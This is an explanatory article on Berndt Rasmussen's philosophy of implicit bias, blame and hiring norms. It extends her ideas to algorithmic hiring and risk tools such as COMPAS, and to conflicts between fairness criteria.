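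The argument from awareness assumes that we are to blame for an act only if we are aware of the mental states that influence it. Holroyd replies that nobody is ever aware of all these states, or even of the most important ones, so the condition would excuse almost everything anyone does. Culture is probably not the only origin of bias, since people from the same culture differ in how biased they are. In some studies, people who thought it important in itself to act without prejudice behaved with less bias than people who were worried about social disapproval.

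Berndt Rasmussen and Burman find the argument from control the most powerful. Holroyd replies that responsibility requires only long-term control. Nobody can play the piano just by deciding to, but anyone can decide to practise. Similarly, before deciding, a recruiter can think of people who do not fit the stereotype, or resolve to behave professionally if the next applicant is a woman mathematician. The effects do not last, so she would have to do this every time.

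This reply depends on whether such exercises work. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman mention a then-unpublished meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, in which interventions changed scores on implicit measures without a corresponding change in behaviour. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman cite it as a reason to doubt that implicit bias directly causes discrimination, but it also weakens the comparison with piano practice.

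Even Saul accepts that people who know they are probably biased can be at fault for doing nothing about it, which is a firmer basis for blame. The examiner could mark the papers without seeing the names, and this doesn't require control over her own mind.

Blame is harder to apportion when the acts are tiny. Criticism of someone for looking away may be out of proportion if it is strong enough to be noticed. And if large inequalities grow out of countless such acts, we would have to blame nearly everyone all the time or pick out a few people arbitrarily. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman therefore focus on groups. Hiring committees and personnel departments make many of the most important decisions, and changing the conditions that produce bias usually takes collective action. The two argue that a department may be responsible for failing to anonymise applications, and that a committee member may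 share responsibility when the committee passes over the best candidate.

They present this wider responsibility as a possible consequence, because it depends on which theory of collective responsibility is correct, and they do not defend one. Their case is most convincing for a personnel department, which has procedures and someone with the authority to change them. It is much less clear what it would mean for a whole nation to be at fault.

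### The employment game

In *The Tyranny of Political Correctness?* (published online in 2023 and in print in 2024), Berndt Rasmussen and her colleague Nicolas Olsson Yaouzis use a game-theoretic model, the employment game, to try to explain two puzzles about hiring. The first is that most people say jobs should go to the best qualified applicant, and this "qualification norm" survives even though employers often break it and few people protest. The second is that many people are suspicious when a member of a minority does get a good job.

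Berndt Rasmussen describes the game in *Invisible discrimination*, a summary for general readers. The players are managers in a large firm that initially employs only white people, and each hires for one section. They know that some Black applicants are highly competent and would benefit the firm, but each manager prefers a racially homogeneous section because it saves trouble. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each manager does what seems best individually and the firm loses talent.

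A social norm can solve the managers' problem. Each manager wants to follow the qualification norm as long as she believes that enough of the others follow it and that enough of them expect her to. In Berndt Rasmussen's summary, the sanction for breaking the norm is protest from the other managers. Protest also informs managers about what the others expect. If someone breaks the norm and nobody objects, the rest have reason to think that nobody expects compliance.

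In the model, implicit bias against Black applicants leads some managers to pass over the best candidate, which happens only when that candidate is Black. The model's main innovation is to explain why managers keep following the norm even after many such mistakes, when one would expect them to lose faith in it. The other managers share the bias, and they can see the new employee's race but usually cannot observe competence directly. They therefore overestimate the white candidate, conclude that the best person got the job and see no reason to protest.

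In an illustration with numbers that are not from the article, a minority applicant merits a score of 8 and a majority applicant a 7, and everyone's bias takes 2 points off the minority applicant's score.

| | Actual merit | Merit as the managers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicant | 8 | 6 |
| Majority applicant | 7 | 7 |

The employer hires the majority applicant and sincerely believes that she has followed the qualification norm. She has broken it, but her colleagues see a 7 chosen over a 6, so they notice no breach and approve. Had she followed the norm and hired the minority applicant, they would have seen a 6 chosen over a 7 and been suspicious. If this kept happening, they might conclude that a norm of "political correctness", which favours minority candidates, had replaced the qualification norm.

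If the minority applicant merited a 10, the managers would see her as an 8, hire her and find nothing odd. With these numbers, both errors occur only when the minority applicant is ahead by less than 2 points.

### Evidence that would test the model

The model explains how a norm can survive frequent violations even if people sincerely support it. It also has the advantage of explaining both puzzles with a single bias. But Berndt Rasmussen calls it a toy model, and there are other possible explanations. Some people may profess the norm without meaning it. Colleagues who know nothing about the applicants have no grounds for protest, whether or not they are biased. Someone who knows that a firm has a diversity policy may suspect favouritism without underrating anyone.

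Researchers have tested employers by sending them identical CVs under different names. Employers are much less likely to invite applicants with Arabic-sounding names to an interview. Berndt Rasmussen and Burman point out that this result alone does not show whether the prejudice is implicit or explicit. They cite a study by Dan-Olof Rooth in which employers' implicit biases predicted lower response rates for Muslim applicants, but their explicit attitudes did not.

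To test the claim about bystanders, researchers could run a different experiment in which they show people the record of someone who has just got a job, vary only the name, and ask whether the best candidate was hired. If the model is right, participants will doubt the minority hire more often. The gap should be wider among people with more implicit bias and narrow when the record includes clear evidence of competence, such as test results. If clear evidence made no difference, a belief in favouritism would be the likelier explanation. A single IAT per participant would be too imprecise, so researchers would need repeated tests or very large groups.

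### Norms against harassment

An earlier paper by Berndt Rasmussen and Olsson Yaouzis, *#MeToo, Social Norms, and Sanctions* (2020), discusses an attempt to change how a norm was enforced. The #MeToo movement spread in October 2017 after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The actress Alyssa Milano called on victims of sexual harassment to unite on social media, and millions of women used the slogan "Me Too", which the activist Tarana Burke had coined in 2006. Women in various professions also published anonymised accounts of harassment at work, from sexist remarks to sexual assault. The movement aimed to reveal the scale of the problem and bring about change.

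In the employment game, these two aims could conflict. Learning that harassment is common may weaken a norm against it, because people stop believing that others comply. Mass protest can offset this by showing that many people expect compliance and are prepared to sanction violations.

This would be difficult to repeat in hiring, because a rejected applicant seldom knows who else applied or how good they were, whereas a woman who has suffered harassment can usually say what happened to her. Anonymous applications can prevent some biased decisions without anyone having to detect them. But colleagues will still see who got the job, and they may keep suspecting favouritism unless they know how the employer chose.

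## How her work bears on algorithmic decisions

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer model's scores or classifications to make or guide decisions about people, as many employers now do when choosing between job applicants. Berndt Rasmussen has no known publication, talk, interview or project on the subject. Her profile at the Institute for Futures Studies lists her specialisms as discrimination, sexism, racism, implicit bias, social norms, democracy and collective decision-making. Neither it nor her older profile at Stockholm University mentions algorithms or AI. She is easy to confuse with Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, the Danish philosopher whose theory of discrimination she revises and who does write about algorithmic fairness.

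Several of her colleagues at the institute study automated decisions. Her own theories can be extended to such decisions, but she has not done this and might not accept the results.

### The institute's research programme

In *Mänsklighetens vägval* ("Humanity's Choice of Path"), the institute's research programme for 2021–2026, Arrhenius describes two opposite effects AI could have on discrimination. A model trained on recruiters' past assessments of applicants will tend to make similar decisions, only faster, and so may entrench existing injustices. But a well-designed model might remove prejudices that affect human recruiters. The use of automated recruitment is growing fast, but Arrhenius writes that little is known about its social effects.

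Arrhenius thanks more than twenty people, including Berndt Rasmussen, for contributing material. He does not say who contributed what, so there is no basis for crediting her with the passages on AI. In the part on discrimination, he cites two of her works: her 2020 article on implicit bias and "Ras i lagen" ("Race in the Law"), an unpublished paper she wrote with him. He cites the second when discussing whether the state should be colour-blind.

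Supporters of a colour-blind state, an ideal most closely associated with France, want official documents and policies to avoid the concept of race. Opponents reply that this makes inequality harder to document and counteract. Arrhenius asks how machine learning affects this dispute. It does so in two fairly clear ways. An auditor needs to know who belongs to a group to check whether a model disadvantages it. Deleting race or sex from the data also does not stop a model from using it indirectly, because other details can act as proxies. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

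The programme also covers decisions by public authorities. One of its examples is COMPAS, an American tool that uses extensive personal information to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court can choose whether to consider the estimate. According to a principle that Arrhenius discusses, a public decision is democratically legitimate only if the people it affects can learn the reasons for it. He sees two problems with such models. Their results are based on people's statistical similarity to others instead of an examination of the individual case, and nobody can explain a particular result except by saying that the defendant resembled earlier reoffenders.

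COMPAS is an imperfect example of the second problem. Outsiders can't inspect it mainly because its formula is a trade secret, and a court could insist on disclosure. Disclosing every number in a large neural network, however, might still not give the defendant a reason they can understand. The first problem would remain even if the model were perfectly transparent, but it also affects human judges who rely on general experience of who reoffends.

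The same demand for reasons would apply to the weighted majority rule if a planner used a model to estimate people's stakes from their address, job and income. A citizen with one vote could reasonably ask why her neighbour had three, and she might not be satisfied to hear that people like him usually have more at stake.

Research on these questions continues at the institute. In 2024, Markus Furendal, who studies what would make AI governance democratically legitimate, joined a project there on automated decision-making in the public sector, according to his Stockholm University page.

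### What happened at a food retailer

Moa Bursell, who led the institute's research theme on discrimination with Berndt Rasmussen, has studied what happens when a company automates its recruitment. Organisations usually justify the change by saying that software is more efficient, ranks candidates more objectively and makes selection more inclusive. In *After the algorithms* (2024), Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis tested the claim about inclusiveness with employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers. They compared the people the company hired in the traditional way with those it hired after an algorithm had screened the applicants.

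Diversity went down, contrary to the company's intentions. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, not to bias in the algorithm itself. They call the decisions managers make after the software has run "meta-algorithmic judgments".

For example, suppose 40 of 100 applicants belong to minorities and the algorithm shortlists 50 people, 20 of them from minorities. The minority share is 40 per cent both before and after the screening. If the managers then hire ten people, only two of them from minorities, the share falls to 20 per cent. The software has had no direct part in the fall, so an audit of the algorithm alone would find nothing wrong.

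The study followed a real company during a transition, which makes it more informative than a laboratory test of the software. But the company did not assign applicants to the two methods at random, which makes it harder to rule out that something else changed at the same time. Researchers at the institute are also studying an interview robot in a municipality, in a project running from 2022 to 2027.

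### When fairness criteria conflict

Even when the software makes the decisions alone, people may disagree about whether it is fair because they count different errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, but about 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, which can be true even when those percentages differ.

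For example, a hiring model might assess two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. In both groups, the model selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| All selected | 50 | 32 |
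| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The model seems fair to the applicants, since equally qualified people have the same chance of being selected in either group. But among those selected, four out of five from group A are qualified and only half from group B. An employer who knows this will be more suspicious of a selected applicant from group B than of one from group A.

The difference follows from the numbers of qualified applicants. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, then:

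share of those selected who are qualified = tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

When t and f are each the same for both groups, and neither is zero, the result is higher for the group with the higher p. So all three rates can be equal only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the model never selects an unqualified person. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a general result of this kind soon after the dispute about COMPAS, as did Alexandra Chouldechova in separate work.

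The employer could raise the figure for group B to 80 per cent by selecting only 4 of its unqualified applicants instead of 16. But then an unqualified applicant would have a 20 per cent chance of being selected in group A and a 5 per cent chance in group B. The employer could also select the same number from each group. If the model selected 50 people from group B, at most 20 of them, or 40 per cent, could be qualified.

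All of these criteria compare one group with another, whereas the harm-based account compares each person only with herself, so it cannot treat unequal rates as wrong in themselves. Frej Klem Thomsen defends an account of this type in *Algorithmic indirect discrimination, fairness and harm* (2023). He argues that harm can explain what is morally bad about indirect algorithmic discrimination. He also argues that leading accounts of fairness face a levelling-down objection, because they can favour a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

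Suppose a screening model detects a disease in 80 per cent of the men who have it and 60 per cent of the women. A hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring a quarter of the cases that the model finds in men. This would satisfy one criterion of fairness, but more men would go untreated and no woman would benefit.

Hiring is different because the number of jobs is usually fixed, so if the model rejects one person, someone else gets the job. Thomsen argues that this can still add to the total harm rather than just shift it, because people and groups differ in how vulnerable they are. If rejection would lower one applicant's well-being by 4 units and her better-off rival's by 2, rejecting her instead of him causes 2 extra units of harm. Berndt Rasmussen similarly holds in her thesis that a person's stake can be larger because she is worse off to begin with.

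This explains why it is usually worse to burden a disadvantaged group. It also implies, though many people will dislike this, that a faulty model favouring poorer applicants over richer ones with better qualifications may cause less harm than an accurate one, at least if one ignores the harm to customers and employers.

### Can a model discriminate without an attitude?

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination does not require hostility. If a model deducts points from women and an employer acts on the scores, the employer treats them worse because they are women, even if he does not know how the model works. There is therefore no need to decide whether the software itself can discriminate.

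It is harder to say whether such discrimination is direct or indirect. In *Why 'Indirect Discrimination' Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept*, Lippert-Rasmussen defines a policy as indirectly discriminatory if it disproportionately disadvantages members of a socially salient group without reflecting an objectionable mental state about them. By this definition, a model that explicitly deducts ten points from every woman discriminates only indirectly if nobody involved in making or using it has such a mental state. Yet a written rule with the same content would be a standard example of direct discrimination.

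The Amazon tool is awkward for the opposite reason. It applied one standard to everybody, like the employer who requires all staff to be tall. But unlike height, the word "women's" could matter to an employer only as a sign of the applicant's sex. In 2025 Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argued that discrimination through such proxies is a third kind, neither direct nor indirect.

Berndt Rasmussen's fourfold scheme for implicit bias suggests another solution. The Amazon tool resembles the examiner who unintentionally gives lower marks to students with foreign names, since in both cases signs of group membership affect the result. If her scheme can cover the examiner, it may also cover proxies without a third category.

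The comparison fails in one respect, because something in the examiner's mind connects the students' names with lower ability, whereas a model's output may reflect only that a word was rare in the CVs of people the company had hired. Insofar as a distinction depends on what happens in someone's mind, it is unclear how it applies to a model.

How much this matters depends on what the categories are used for. Courts need them because the law often treats direct and indirect discrimination differently. In ethics, Lippert-Rasmussen denies that indirect discrimination is wrong in itself. Someone who agrees with him, or who holds a harm-based account, can leave the classification open and ask how the model affects people.

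### Harm compared with what?

Whether a model harms Sara, who will be at level 10 with the job and 6 without it, depends on what would have happened otherwise. We could compare the model with at least two alternatives, the recruiter it replaced and the same model without the fault.

The two comparisons can lead to very different results. Arrhenius cites Swedish experiments with fictitious applications in which employers no longer discriminated against women at this stage of recruitment, whatever the occupation, but discriminated extensively against people with Arabic, African and Slavic names. Suppose a faulty model rejects both Sara and an equally qualified man with an Arabic name, whose levels are also 10 and 6. If the old recruiter would have hired Sara but not him, then compared with the recruiter, the model harms her by 4 units and does not harm him. Compared with a corrected model that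 would have selected each of them, it harms both by 4.

A company deciding whether to buy the model has good reason to use the first comparison, because refusing a model that discriminates less than its recruiters may leave applicants worse off. But the recruiters' prejudice would be a strange standard for what the rejected man with the Arabic name could have expected. Berndt Rasmussen's approach points to the second comparison for judging whether he suffers wrongful discrimination, because it removes the unequal treatment, as in the case of the fired woman.

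This comparison is easier in one respect with software, because an auditor can change the name on an application and see whether the score changes, whereas nobody can rerun an employer's decision with a male applicant. The auditor still has to decide what else to change. If the applicant becomes a man, a women's chess club listed on the application could become a men's club, an ordinary chess club or nothing. Lily Hu's objection about the harassing boss applies here too, because each choice depends on a view about what counts as part of being a woman.

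Suppose that two employers must both approve Sara and that each uses the same faulty model. If only the first had corrected its copy, the second would still have rejected her, so on the simple counterfactual test the first does not harm her. Berndt Rasmussen's hybrid concept of harm solved this problem when the employers judged Sara themselves, because each held her sex against her. It may not solve the problem when the employers have no prejudice and simply trust the software.

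Whether the hybrid concept adds anything here depends on what counts as worse treatment. If Sara suffers a non-welfarist harm only when she is the object of a bad motive or attitude, it adds nothing. If it is enough that an employer judges her by a standard that penalises her sex, each employer harms her. The second reading would make the concept more useful for algorithms, but would also move it further from the attitudes that Berndt Rasmussen uses to explain the harm. A defender of this reading would have to explain why an unequal standard is bad for Sara even when she loses nothing by it.

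The developer's case is easier. If the developer had corrected the model before selling it, both employers would have approved Sara and her level would have been 10. The simple test therefore finds that the developer caused a harm of 4 units, although neither employer did. Because a fault in one product can affect many decisions, the test works better for whoever could have removed the fault than for each individual user of the product.

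A developer or personnel department can plead lack of control less plausibly than a biased recruiter can, because a model is much easier to test and change than one's own automatic reactions. Like recruiters who know they are probably biased, a department that has reason to suspect a fault in its model may be to blame for not checking.

### Would biased onlookers notice?

In the employment game, managers do not notice discrimination because they share the bias behind it and cannot see competence directly. They see the minority applicant who merits an 8 as a 6, and so rank that applicant below the majority applicant who merits a 7. A model could make this better or worse, depending on what it has learned.

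A model trained on the managers' past ratings will learn to give the minority applicant a 6. It will recommend the majority applicant, and the managers will see nothing wrong because the recommendation matches their own ratings. A model trained on accurate information about job performance may give the minority applicant an 8 and recommend her. The managers, who rate her a 6 and the majority applicant a 7, will then think the model has chosen the weaker candidate. They may conclude that someone has programmed the software to be politically correct and, if they have the last word, overrule it.

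Managers' old bias does not fully explain the result at the food retailer. If they overruled the model only because of that bias, they should have ended up hiring roughly as they did before, but diversity fell. Managers may also become less careful about merit once they believe that the software has checked for it. If everyone on the shortlist has passed the test, choosing the person who seems to fit in best may no longer feel like a breach of the qualification norm, and colleagues would have even less reason to protest.

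Company records could help distinguish these explanations. If bias against the model's recommendations is the cause, managers should overrule the model more often when its first choice is a minority applicant. If managers have relaxed, differences in score between shortlisted candidates should affect their choices less than differences in qualifications did before.

Records also let an auditor detect discrimination without relying on what onlookers perceive, but only with a suitable measure of merit. An auditor who checks the first model against the managers' ratings will find it perfectly accurate, because it predicts a 6 and the managers gave a 6. Checking it against later performance is better, but the company never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

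The performance of the people the company hired may provide a clue. With these numbers, a minority applicant has to merit more than 9 to beat a majority applicant who merits 7. If minority employees consistently do better than majority colleagues hired for the same jobs, the company has probably held them to a higher standard. This test can mislead when the groups differ in other ways, and it fails if the same managers assess performance, since they will see a 9 as a 7. The auditor would need a measure that the managers' bias does not affect, such as the number of errors an employee makes at the till.
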